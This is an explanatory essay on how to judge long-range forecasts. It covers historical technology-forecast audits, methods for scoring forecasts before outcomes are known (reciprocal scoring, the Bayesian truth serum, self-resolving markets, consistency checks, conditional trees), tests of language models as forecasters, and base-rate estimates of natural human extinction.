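Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, describes how Albright's panel scored forecasts. Each judge gave a forecast 1 if it was remarkable and had come true, 2 if it was good and had come true, 3 if it had not happened yet, and 4 or 5 if it was wrong or absurd. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average was 2 or lower. Under this rule, a forecast can fail even if most judges think it came true. For example, if five judges give 2 and three give 3, the average is about 2.4. A forecast can also pass when only half the judges think it came true, if four give 1 and four give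 3. The judges differed greatly in how many forecasts they accepted, and they disagreed most about vague ones, such as new techniques for keeping fit.

After commissioning Mullins's study, Open Philanthropy noticed other problems with treating every forecast as a date. A 1978 report predicted that 55.2% of Canadian women of working age would have jobs in 1990. The actual figure was 58.5%, which most people would call close. The study still counted the forecast as a failure, because the rate had reached 55% in 1985, five years early, and its rule allowed an error of only 3.6 years. A 1975 description of the antennas that would be in use in 1985 also failed, because the same antennas had been in place since 1972.

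Kott and Perconti asked only whether a working system existed somewhere in the world, not whether armies had adopted it, because adoption depends on wars and budgets. Their result also depends on how they counted partly correct statements. The share that were right is 81% if every statement at least half true counts, and 73% if only those more than half true do.

They also report that 89% of the statements pointed to a promising area in which research is still active. This test is too easy, because nuclear fusion would have passed it in every decade since the 1950s. It may still suit someone choosing research projects, and the National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) likewise argues that a forecast can succeed without being accurate. But the 89% is of little use to a government that needs to know what will exist in 2050.

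### Seven reasons why the records teach little

In Open Philanthropy's review, Muehlhauser gives seven reasons why he learned so little from old forecasts, one of which is vague wording. A 1964 forecast said that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. By contrast, a 1972 forecast that the concentration of carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 can be checked, and it was wrong, because the concentration was about 370. Some predictions from 1964 were so loose that they seemed to have come true before they were made. Mullins gives the example of a light, rocket-type weapon for soldiers, which the forecasters expected by 1984, although the bazooka dates from 1942.

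Missing data can also make even a precise forecast hard to evaluate. Several of the forecasts that Mullins checked concerned gross national product, a measure that has since gone out of use, or countries that no longer exist, such as Yugoslavia.

Another reason is the lack of stated probabilities, without which nobody can measure calibration. Kahn and Wiener gave a rare indication of their confidence. They listed 25 further innovations as "less likely", by which they meant even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, or a probability between 17% and 83%. They must therefore have given each of the 100 "very likely" innovations a probability above 83%. Only 45% came true by Albright's count, so Muehlhauser concludes that they were hugely overconfident. A list of very likely innovations is hard to read as anything other than a set of predictions, although Kahn and Wiener wrote that they were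 not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future.

Nobody can tell whether a success rate is impressive without a baseline. In one study that Kott and Perconti cite, forecasters in 1981 said which of 18 developments in mental health care would happen over the next 30 years, and they were right about 13. Someone who tossed a coin would do that well about 5% of the time, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive. Mullins estimated that a random guess at a date would succeed 21% of the time. Her results don't support her conclusion that all seven forecasting methods in her sample did better, because forecasts based on expert opinion succeeded only 17% of the time and her test could only have shown that a method was worse than guessing. Some of the forecasts also had no date to guess, such as one that fusion would not be a significant source of energy in 2000.

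Muehlhauser adds that forecasters had weak incentives to be accurate. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with the most prominent studies ever went back to check them.

The records also cannot show which methods work, because nobody assigned methods to forecasters at random. In Mullins's sample, forecasts based on numerical trends succeeded 49% of the time, far more often than expert opinion, but nearly all the expert opinions came from a single 1964 RAND Corporation report. Results also varied widely between reports that used the same method. Among those that extended numerical trends, a NASA report on space had a success rate of 68%, and one by the UN's food agency had 20%.

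Muehlhauser's last reason is that the earlier forecasts may have little relevance to Open Philanthropy's own. Its staff know that starting from base rates helps, and many have practised calibration, which earlier forecasters probably had not. But they write their forecasts quickly, often about things that have never happened. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto 2022) reports that the staff's forecasts were no less accurate over longer horizons, but few of those horizons can have been as long as Kahn and Wiener's.

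### Rewriting a vague forecast

The forecasters of 1964 also expected a central data storage facility "with wide access for general or specialized information retrieval" between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser points out that this came true in different decades depending on whether wide access means access for thousands, millions or billions of people. They could have written this instead:

> Before 1 January 1992, will at least 10% of households in the United States have equipment at home that lets them search written information stored on a computer in another building? Equipment that only connects the user to a human operator does not count. The answer will come from the Census Bureau's household surveys or, if the Bureau did not ask about such equipment, from the median of all published national surveys of at least 1,000 households that did. If there are none, the question is void. The probability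 is 30%.

A stranger could resolve this forecast without knowing anything about the people who wrote it, because the wording gives a number, a place, a deadline, a rule for a borderline case, a source, and a substitute in case the source fails. The probability lets readers score the forecast.

The new version is also much narrower. It leaves out offices, universities and libraries, where many people first used such systems, and it drops the idea of a *central* facility. It would almost certainly have resolved as "no", because few American homes were online by the end of 1991. But the French state telephone service had by then put Minitel terminals, which could search directories and other databases, into millions of homes. A forecaster who understood where the technology was going could therefore have been marked wrong for naming the wrong country. Asking several questions with different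 countries and thresholds would reduce this risk, but the forecaster would still have to guess what form the technology would take.

The alternative is to let people judge a loosely worded claim when the time comes. The forecaster writes down the claim, her reasons, and examples of what would and would not count, and names the judges. Open Philanthropy describes a question on Metaculus, a forecasting website, about whether two groups would produce "fairly convincing evidence" by the end of 2018 that their low-energy nuclear devices generated excess heat. Two named people were to settle it, and a panel of three physicists would vote if they disagreed.

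Someone who answers a question that judges will settle is partly forecasting their verdict. Suppose she thinks the claim has a 60% chance of coming true in the sense she intends. She expects the judges to say "yes" 90% of the time if it does and 20% of the time if it doesn't. Her forecast of their verdict should then be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62%. Judges also cost money and may refuse to serve. Over several decades they may die, so it would be safer to have whoever holds a particular office, such as president of a scientific academy, appoint a panel in the year the question falls due.

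A published statistic is better for checking a forecast when the forecaster cares about something that people already measure, such as carbon dioxide in the air. If she cares about what a technology will do for people and can't foresee what it will look like, judges are better. But judges can't settle a forecast whose author never decided what it meant. One of the 1964 forecasts was for "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases by 2000, which could mean a single universal vaccine or the wide use of many ordinary ones. A panel in 2000 would have had to guess which was meant.

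### Generous and strict graders

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, takes a more favourable view of the record. He worked with the consultancy Arb Research, which graded predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. In *The track record of futurists seems ... fine*, published on his blog, Cold Takes, Karnofsky (2022) concludes that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". He explains that they thought carefully about technology and were not famous merely for having been right. Choosing them therefore avoids the main fault of anecdotal lists, which include people because of a famous success or failure.

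Dan Luu, a software engineer, is much stricter. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that all of them had poor records. He rates 3% of the physicist Michio Kaku's predictions as correct and 10% of the business writer Patrick Dixon's. An admirer of the inventor Ray Kurzweil had claimed 86% for him, counting 115 correct predictions out of 147 and 12 more that were off by a year or two. Luu graded the list that the admirer cited and got 7%. The size of that gap has more to do with the graders than with Kurzweil, but Luu identifies a real weakness in Kurzweil's method. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that human life expectancy was rising by almost half a year annually and would be rising by more than a year annually within a decade. The actual rate was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States.

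Luu concludes that good forecasters know their subject deeply and learn from their mistakes, while bad ones apply one big idea to everything. His evidence about good forecasters is weak because, as he admits, he chose them from memory. One of them, the economist Bryan Caplan, scored 100%, mostly by making cautious predictions and betting against other people's rash ones. His score is therefore little evidence about whether anyone can foresee a new technology.

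The graders also disagree about whether forecasters are too optimistic. Scientific American reviewed Asimov's 1964 predictions and concluded that almost every new technology takes longer to arrive than science-fiction writers imagine. Mullins and Fye and colleagues found that events happened earlier than predicted about as often as later. But Mullins could measure this only for the 236 forecasts in her final sample whose events had happened. The other 187 had not come true, and many were presumably too optimistic, so the magazine may well be right.

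No systematic study of technology forecasts since 2023 appears to have changed this picture. The main new evidence on long-range forecasting comes from Tetlock and colleagues, whose work covers nuclear proliferation and borders. Open Philanthropy added a reference to that work in March 2023. Grading more old books would enlarge the sample, but nobody can now recover the probabilities their authors left out.

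## Scoring a forecast before its outcome is known

Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 against the outcome for another 74 years, even if it states a probability. Some researchers have therefore tried scoring a forecast against other people's instead. Others check whether one person's answers contradict each other, or look for events in the next few years that would change a long-range estimate.

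### Predicting another group's median

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes recruiting people with good forecasting records and dividing them into groups that cannot communicate. The organisers pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the median forecast of the other group, whose members face the same incentive. The organisers can compute that median as soon as everyone has answered, so they can pay within days.

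Suppose two groups of five people forecast the probability that more than 10 billion people will be alive in 2100. The first group's forecasts are 40%, 50%, 55%, 60% and 70%, so their median is 55%. Each member of the second group gets a penalty equal to the squared distance between their forecast and that median. Ana says 60%, so her penalty is (0.60 − 0.55)² = 0.0025. Another member of her group, who trusts IHME's lower projection, says 20% and gets a penalty of 0.1225, 49 times as large.

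Let *m* be the other group's median and *q* Ana's report. Her expected penalty is

(*q* − E[*m*])² + Var(*m*)

She cannot affect the variance, so she should report the median she expects. If she believes 60%, and thinks the other group has seen the same evidence and reasoned about as well as she has, she expects their median to be 60% too. She therefore does best by reporting what she believes, and so does everyone else. This makes honest reporting an *equilibrium*, meaning that nobody gains by changing her own report while the others keep theirs.

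There are other equilibria. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who forecast how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century and win a prize only if they all give the same number. All three could do serious research and answer 500 million, do a quick search and answer 100 million, or do nothing and answer zero. In each case, anyone who deviates loses the prize. They point out that only the careful answer remains an equilibrium if everyone knows that one of the three always works hard. But this depends on the rule that all three must agree. One diligent person in a group of twelve hardly changes the median, so in practice the organisers need groups in which most people are known to be diligent.

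Forecasters also lose the incentive to report honestly when they have evidence that the others lack. Suppose Ana finds an untranslated study of fertility that lowers her own estimate from 60% to 30%. If she thinks there is a 25% chance that the study will also convince the other group, she expects a median of 0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 60% = 52.5%, so she should report that. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the study, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But whoever finds it would still have to persuade about half of her team before the median moved much.

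Larger teams do not correct an error that both groups share. If the UN's estimate of long-run fertility is too high and both groups start from its projection, forecasters who accept it will say about 60% and score almost perfectly, while anyone who notices the mistake and says 20% will lose money. The scores measure how well Ana predicts informed opinion, so they are only as good a guide to 2100 as that opinion is.

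### Two tests of reciprocal scoring

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues had 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including the price of oil, COVID-19 cases in India and the temperature in Sydney. They randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group competed for $100 prizes for accuracy. Another competed to come closest to the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters, people with top records in earlier tournaments of short-range questions. In the control group, the researchers chose the prizewinners at random.

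The table gives each group's median error on a standardised scale, where lower is better and the control group's average is zero. The errors in the right-hand column also take into account the participants' estimates of how uncertain each quantity was.

| Group | Best guess only | All five percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Scored on outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored against the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
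| Not scored | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

The two scored groups did about equally well on best guesses, and both beat the control group. The people scored on outcomes did slightly better on the full set of percentiles (*p* = 0.03).

This is good evidence that people will work as hard to predict a panel's forecasts as to predict actual events, but it tests only part of the method. The superforecasters were competing for prizes based on actual outcomes, so the participants were predicting people who had a reason to be accurate. On a question about 2100, each group would only be trying to predict the other group's forecasts.

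In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters predicted each other's median forecasts of American deaths from COVID-19, both as things stood and under 13 policies or combinations of policies. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. But their combined median forecast was 280,000 deaths in 2020, when the United States reported nearly 379,000, and about 110,000 in 2021, when it reported nearly 317,000 in the first nine months alone.

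The study had no comparison group scored on outcomes, so it can't establish whether reciprocal scoring caused the underestimate. Even so, it shows that two teams can agree closely without communicating and both be far too low. In a survey afterwards, 7 of 19 participants admitted they had sometimes reported something other than their real belief. Researchers have since used the method for questions about human extinction, where no one will be able to compare forecasts with outcomes in this way.

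### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

Under reciprocal scoring, a person who disagrees with the majority loses money by admitting it. The psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed a way round this in *Science* in 2004, which he called the *Bayesian truth serum*. Each respondent gives her own answer to a multiple-choice question and also predicts what share of respondents will choose each option. Someone who chooses answer *k* scores

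ln(*x*ₖ / *y*ₖ) + *α* Σⱼ *x*ⱼ ln(*p*ⱼ / *x*ⱼ)

Here *x*ₖ is the share of people who chose *k*, and *y*ₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. The respondent's prediction for option *j* is *p*ⱼ, and *α* is a positive number that sets how much her predictions count. The part before the plus sign is positive if her answer is more common than people predicted. The rest is a penalty for inaccurate predictions, which is zero if she gets every share right.

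Suppose 40% of respondents answer "yes" when asked whether more than 10 billion people will be alive in 2100, but the average prediction for the share of "yes" answers was only 25%. Everyone who answered "yes" scores ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47, although they are in the minority. If the average prediction for the share of "no" answers was 74% and the actual share is 60%, everyone who answered "no" scores ln(0.60/0.74) = −0.21. With *α* = 1, anyone who predicted 25% "yes" and 75% "no" also loses 0.05.

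The formula rewards honest answers because a person's own opinion is evidence about what others think. Someone who believes "yes" has seen reasons to believe it, and other people may have seen them too. She should therefore expect "yes" to be more common than the average respondent does, so answering "yes" gives her the best expected score.

Prelec's proof assumes that there are many respondents, that they reason by Bayes' rule from the same starting beliefs, and that people who hold the same opinion have the same evidence. According to Karger and colleagues, later experiments found that the truth serum made answers to online surveys more honest. But honest answers can still be wrong, and if most demographers sincerely overestimate fertility, the method gives them no reason to reconsider.

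### Letting a later forecast stand in for the outcome

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market that also combines people's information. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts, and replace the current one with their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability. The last forecast, *r*, then takes the place of the outcome. A person who changed the forecast from *s* to *q* receives

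*r* ln(*q* / *s*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*) / (1 − *s*))

If Ana raises the forecast from 50% to 60%, she earns 0.06 when the last person says 70% and loses 0.02 when the last person says 50%. People who repeat the current forecast earn nothing, so a group that does no work gets no reward, unlike the three people who all answered zero.

The last forecast is a reasonable substitute for the outcome because the person making it has seen everyone else's forecast and has evidence of her own. However, Ana might gain by exaggerating if the last person believes her forecast. The designers therefore pay the last *k* people a flat fee and base nobody's reward on a forecast made soon after their own. They prove that Ana's influence shrinks as more people with independent evidence follow her.

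Their formula shows how many people this takes. Suppose each later forecaster has one clue that points to the right answer 70% of the time. Then 45 forecasters are enough to guarantee that the forecast Ana expects from the last of them is within one percentage point of what she believes. If the clues are right only 60% of the time, the guarantee requires 149 forecasters.

The proof also assumes that all forecasters are rational, indifferent to risk and known to be so, that they start from the same beliefs, and that their clues are independent of each other once the outcome is given. The last assumption is the least realistic for world population in 2100, because nearly everyone who forecasts it has read the UN's projections. Forty-five forecasts based on one report contain little more evidence than the report does.

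Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that experiments with related mechanisms have been few, with mixed results. One apparent success, a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, is not relevant because the traders expected the organisers to settle it on the results, so they had the usual reason to be accurate. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) recounts that the organisers instead settled it at its final prices because the replications were running late. Those prices turned out to be right in 75% of cases.

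### Contradictions that a bettor can exploit

Ana's answers can reveal a mistake even if nobody else makes a forecast. Suppose she answers four questions about world population on different days:

| Question | Ana's answer |
|---|---|
| Will it peak before 2100? | 80% |
| If it peaks, will it be above 10 billion in 2100? | 50% |
| If it does not peak, will it be above 10 billion in 2100? | 90% |
| Will it be above 10 billion in 2100? | 70% |

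The first three answers imply a chance of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 58% for the last question, but Ana said 70%. Ben can profit from the difference. He sells her a ticket for 70 cents that pays a dollar if population is above 10 billion in 2100. He then buys two tickets from her at the prices her other answers imply. One costs 40 cents and pays a dollar if population is above 10 billion after a peak, and the other costs 18 cents and pays a dollar if it is above 10 billion without one. If population ends up above 10 billion, each owes the other a dollar. Otherwise neither owes anything. Either way, Ben keeps the 12 cents he makes today from the trades.

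The contradiction proves that at least one of Ana's answers is wrong, but not which one. She could lower the 70% to 58%, or keep it and raise the 50% to 65%. Either change would make her answers coherent, but they could still be far from the truth.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this idea into a test for large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. They measure a contradiction by the profit a bettor could guarantee himself against a particular kind of automated market. If a model gives probability *p* to an event and *q* to its opposite, the profit is

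−2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*))

The measure of inconsistency is zero when the two answers, *p* and *q*, add up to 100%. It is 0.01 for answers of 50% and 60%, and nearly 0.06 for answers of 89% and 1%, although both sums are ten points away from 100%. The second value is higher because the market uses the logarithmic score, which gives more weight to errors near 0% or 100%.

An earlier study by Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often contradicted themselves on checks as simple as this one. Paleka and colleagues applied ten checks to models available in 2024. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the better models, was often inconsistent when asked for the probabilities of an event and its opposite. In more than half of these tests, its answers were at least as inconsistent as giving 50% to one and 60% to the other.

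They also compared the models' consistency with their Brier scores on questions that had resolved by August 2024. A positive correlation in the table means that more consistent models were also more accurate.

| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions based on news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probabilities multiply correctly | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
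| "A or B" fits with A and B separately | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check did best, perhaps because passing it takes some understanding of how events are connected. The combined result is less impressive because models that do well on one task tend to do well on others. Their error rates on a general-knowledge exam also correlated with the same Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38. A second measure of inconsistency gave stronger combined correlations, of 0.85 and 0.66, but the researchers warn that they tested only a limited range of models.

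Consistency is a poor target for improving forecasts. In a further experiment, the researchers built a system that adjusted a model's answers to remove contradictions. The answers became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably on other checks, and the forecasts did not become reliably more accurate. A model that gives a forecast of 50% on every question would also pass several of the checks. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by the end of 2028, which will eventually make it possible to test the link between consistency and accuracy on forecasts made a few years ahead. Until then, the evidence for that link comes from questions that resolved within months.

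### How much an early event changes a long-range risk

Forecasters can also break a distant question into nearer ones. In a *conditional tree*, they choose an event that could happen within a few years and estimate the chance of the distant outcome if the event happens and if it does not. They can then split each branch again in the same way.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance to a nuclear war before 2100 that kills more than 100 million people. She considers whether Chinese and American ships will fire on each other in the next five years. She thinks that such a clash would have a 40% chance of happening in a world that is heading for the war, and a 10% chance in a world that is not. By Bayes' rule, a clash multiplies the odds of the war by 40/10:

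(5/95) × (40/10) = 0.21, which is a probability of 17.4%

If five years pass without a clash, she multiplies the odds by 60/90 instead, and the probability falls to 3.4%. She puts the probability of a clash at 0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 11.5%. Her estimate will therefore most likely fall slightly, but there is a modest chance that it will rise a lot.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, proposed a formula for finding the most useful early events. A panel estimates the chance of the distant outcome, *X*, if the early event *A* happens and if it does not. The *evidence ratio* is

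|mean *P*(*X* | *A*) − mean *P*(*X* | not *A*)| ÷ (*ε* + average standard deviation within the two branches)

where *ε* is a small constant. If the panel's averages are 17.4% and 3.4%, and the typical disagreement within each branch is 7 points, the ratio is about 2. It would be close to zero if the early event were a baseball team winning the World Series. A high ratio means that the panel expects the event to change its estimate by a lot compared with its members' disagreements.

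The formula does not include the chance that *A* happens, so it can give a high ratio to an event that will almost certainly never occur. The researchers give the example of a Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo, which would greatly raise the risk of extinction but which they think has a less than 1 in 100,000 chance of happening. A forecaster who watches for it will learn almost nothing, so the researchers suggest looking for events that are reasonably likely and would still change people's minds.

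A forecaster who gave an 11.5% chance that ships would exchange fire will get an ordinary Brier score once the outcome is known. The estimate that such a clash should raise the risk of war to 17.4% can't be scored this way, because it depends on how often such clashes come before enormous nuclear wars, and no such war has happened. Karger and colleagues propose that teams predict each other's estimates for such branches, though they accept that agreement between teams may reflect shared misconceptions. The main benefit of a tree is that people who disagree about 2100 can find out which near-term events they disagree about and commit in advance to changing their minds.

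### AI systems as forecasters

Language models can answer thousands of such near-term questions cheaply, and they have become good at it. For *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues used AI agents to write 1,499 questions from news articles and company forecasts in the autumn of 2025. In late October, other agents searched the web for evidence, which models turned into probabilities. A further set of agents resolved the questions in January. A person who checked 100 of the resolutions found four mistakes.

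| Forecaster | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.134 |
| GPT-5 | 0.149 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.179 |
| Always saying 29%, the share that resolved "yes" | 0.207 |

The bottom row is calculated from the published results and uses a base rate that nobody knew in October, but the best model still beat it by about a third. Bosse and colleagues work for FutureSearch, which builds forecasting agents, but asking about events that have not happened yet is a sound design. Companies have since released stronger models, which probably do better.

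Most tests of AI forecasters have been backtests, because researchers don't want to wait months for results. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) found in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that information about the future often leaks into these tests. Sometimes the choice of question gives away the answer. For example, if a test compiled in 2025 from resolved questions includes whether Queen Elizabeth will live to 100, the answer must be "no", because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. At least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known test had a flaw of this kind, as did at least 10% in another.

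Search engines also leak information about later events. When the researchers searched for "wuhan" and excluded everything published after 2018, the results still prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only with the pandemic. Models may also have been trained on information from after their official cutoff dates. The test by Bosse and colleagues largely avoids these problems, although some of the questions may already have resolved when Gemini 3 Pro came out. That model used the evidence collected in October, so a leak could only have come from its training.

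Even a clean result would be weak evidence about 2100. The questions had at most ten weeks to run when the agents gathered their evidence. Over ten weeks, a forecaster can do well by knowing the latest news, the official timetable and how rarely things change quickly. None of this helps much over 74 years. In Tetlock and colleagues' study, human forecasters lost most of their skill on borders when the horizon grew from 5 years to 25, though not on nuclear proliferation. The 1,499 questions are also less varied than their number suggests. For example, 121 concerned diplomacy over the war in Gaza, so a single ceasefire could have settled many of them.

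Researchers cannot fill this gap with a long backtest. To test how well a model forecasts 50 years ahead, they would have to ask it to predict 2026 using only what was known in 1976, but current models were trained on texts about the years in between. Researchers could train a model only on texts from before 1976, but it would have much less to learn from, so its results would be a poor guide to a modern model's abilities.

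Paleka and colleagues also warn that a model may match human forecasters by copying them, since many test questions come from websites where people have already posted probabilities. This is a greater problem for forecasts of world population in 2100, because the model was almost certainly trained on the UN's projections. It could do very well at reciprocal scoring by repeating what experts usually say, and further training could improve its consistency score by removing contradictions, all without any new information about 2100.

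## Human extinction from natural causes: a base rate with no past events

Humans have never gone extinct, so forecasters have no past events from which to calculate a base rate. They could estimate the risk from each known natural hazard, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, but they would miss any hazard that nobody has thought of. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) instead estimates how high the yearly risk from all natural causes together could be, given how long humans have survived. The result is only an upper limit, but it covers unknown hazards too.

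### How long humans have survived

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the natural risk of extinction were 1 in 14,000 every year, the chance of surviving that long would be

(1 − 1/14,000)²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0000006

or slightly less than one in a million. The researchers therefore consider a rate above 1 in 14,000 almost impossible. At 1 in 87,000, the chance of surviving is about 10%, so they call a rate above that unlikely. If the risk changed over time, the same limits apply to its average.

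These figures are the chance of surviving at a given rate, not the chance that the rate is right. Thomas (2024) notes in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that someone who began with a strong belief in a high rate could still hold it. Survival favours a rate close to zero over a rate of 1 in 87,000 by 10 to 1. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should now give the higher rate a probability of about 9%, but someone who thought the higher rate 20 times as likely should still give it 67%. The limit of 1 in 14,000 is much more secure, because odds of a million to one outweigh almost any reasonable starting opinion.

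The limits also depend on when the record starts:

| Start of the record | Years | Rate with a 10% chance of survival | Rate with a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Older fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| First members of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

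The bottom row gives the strictest limits, but it measures the survival of the genus *Homo* rather than of a single species. Several species of *Homo*, including the Neanderthals, died out during those two million years. A group of species is less likely to die out than any one of its members, and the genus now has only one species.

### Other species and past disasters

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked their limits against the fossil record of other animals. The highest estimate they cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per species per million years, or a yearly risk of about 1 in 560,000. This is well below the limits from the 200,000-year record but above the limit of 1 in 870,000 from the whole genus. The median hominin species (humans and their extinct relatives) lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. If the risk was constant, those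 lifespans imply yearly rates of roughly 1 in 900,000 and 1 in 1.4 million.

The frequency of known disasters is also consistent with a yearly extinction risk below 1 in 87,000. Asteroids at least five kilometres across hit the earth about once in six million years. The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or one every 30 million years. Eruptions that eject more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material are much more frequent, occurring every 17,000 years by one recent estimate. If so, humans have already survived about a dozen of them. The largest eruption of the past two million years, at Toba in Indonesia, happened 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it.

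### Laplace's rule

An upper limit is not yet a forecast. To get a probability from a record without events, forecasters often use a rule that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the eighteenth century. It starts from the assumption that the yearly probability of the event, *p*, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The chance of *n* quiet years is then the average of (1 − *p*)ⁿ over all those values:

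∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1/(*n* + 1)

By the same calculation, the chance of *n* + *m* quiet years is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing this by 1/(*n* + 1) gives the chance that the next *m* years are quiet if the first *n* were, which is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). The chance of at least one event in the next *m* years is whatever remains:

*m*/(*n* + *m* + 1)

After 200,000 years without extinction, the chance of a natural extinction in the 74 years to 2100 is 74/200,075, or about 0.04%. A record of 315,000 years reduces it to 0.02%, and one of two million years to 0.004%.

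Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years. The rule gives a 74/156 chance, or 47%, that someone will do so by 2100. This figure is much less stable. If a forecaster believes that the end of the Cold War in 1991 changed the risk so much that earlier years are irrelevant, she has only 34 years to count, and her estimate rises to 68%. It rises even if she excluded the earlier years because she thinks the world has become safer.

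She could also start the record with the first nuclear test, in July 1945, so that it includes the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) gives a formula for records that contain events. If *S* events happened in *T* years, the chance of none in the next *t* years is (1 + *t*/*T*)⁻⁽ˢ⁺¹⁾. Counting the two bombings as one event gives a 73% chance of another by 2100.

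Sevilla and Erdil developed their version because Laplace's rule gives different answers for different units of time. Suppose a region has had no earthquake for ten years. If the decade counts as one trial, the chance of an earthquake in the next decade is 1/3. If each year is a trial, the chance is 10/21, or 48%. Before any observations, the assumption that all probabilities are equally likely implies a 50% chance of an earthquake in the first decade when applied to decades, but 91% when applied to years. Their formula gives 50% for the next decade in any unit, although they warn that its estimates are still too high when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait.

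*Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession*, a post on the forum LessWrong, traces the same fault to the 50% chance that the rule gives an event in the first period, and recommends a lower starting figure based on comparable cases or common sense. If the chance in the first year is 1/(*b* + 1), a simple extension of the rule gives *m*/(*n* + *m* + *b*), where Laplace's own rule has *b* = 1. The starting figure matters enormously for nuclear weapons and hardly at all for natural extinction, unless it is extremely low:

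| Assumed chance in the first year | Nuclear weapon used in war by 2100 | Natural extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (Laplace) | 47% | 0.037% |
| 1% | 29% | 0.037% |
| 0.1% | 6% | 0.037% |
| One in a million | 0.007% | 0.006% |

Starting from 50% rather than 0.1% makes little difference after 200,000 years of evidence, but it still matters after 81 years. One in a million is a reasonable starting figure for the natural extinction of a mammal species, so 0.04% is probably too high. One in a million would be absurd for the use of nuclear weapons, because the United States had already used them twice when the 81 years without nuclear use began.

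The result also depends on which event the forecaster chooses. Since 1945 nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war, no nuclear war has killed a billion people, and none has killed everyone. Laplace's rule gives each of these events a 47% chance by 2100, although the last is much less likely than the first. A forecaster can avoid this by applying the rule only to the mildest event and separately estimating how often it would lead to the worse ones. The second estimate needs a different reference class, since there have been no nuclear wars in the past 81 years to examine.

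### If humans had died out, nobody would know

People who study the human past will always find that humans survived it, however dangerous it was. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that survival is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

In their example, there is a 50% chance of a supervolcanic eruption in a million years, and humans have a 10% chance of surviving one. Of every 100 possible histories, 50 have no eruption, 5 have an eruption that humans survive, and 45 have an eruption that kills everyone. Survivors find an eruption in only 5 of 55 histories, or 9%, so the real chance of 50% is 5.5 times as high as the record suggests. The gap is larger for deadlier eruptions. The researchers conclude that nobody should trust estimates from the historical record for an event that would certainly kill everyone. They think the problem is worst for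 hazards known mainly from traces on earth, such as asteroid craters, and smaller for exploding stars, which astronomers can also count in other galaxies.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this effect could distort their limits. They assumed that humans can study their own past only after a further step, such as inventing language or science, and considered only histories in which humans reach that step. If the step happens by chance at a constant rate, the limit of 1 in 87,000 weakens to 1 in 53,000 at most, and the limit of 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 12,000.

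The effect is small because survivors in a very dangerous world would usually have a short history. Suppose the step takes a million years on average, while extinction typically comes after 1,000 years. The few species that complete the step before going extinct will mostly have done so within about 1,000 years, so their scientists would not find a 200,000-year record.

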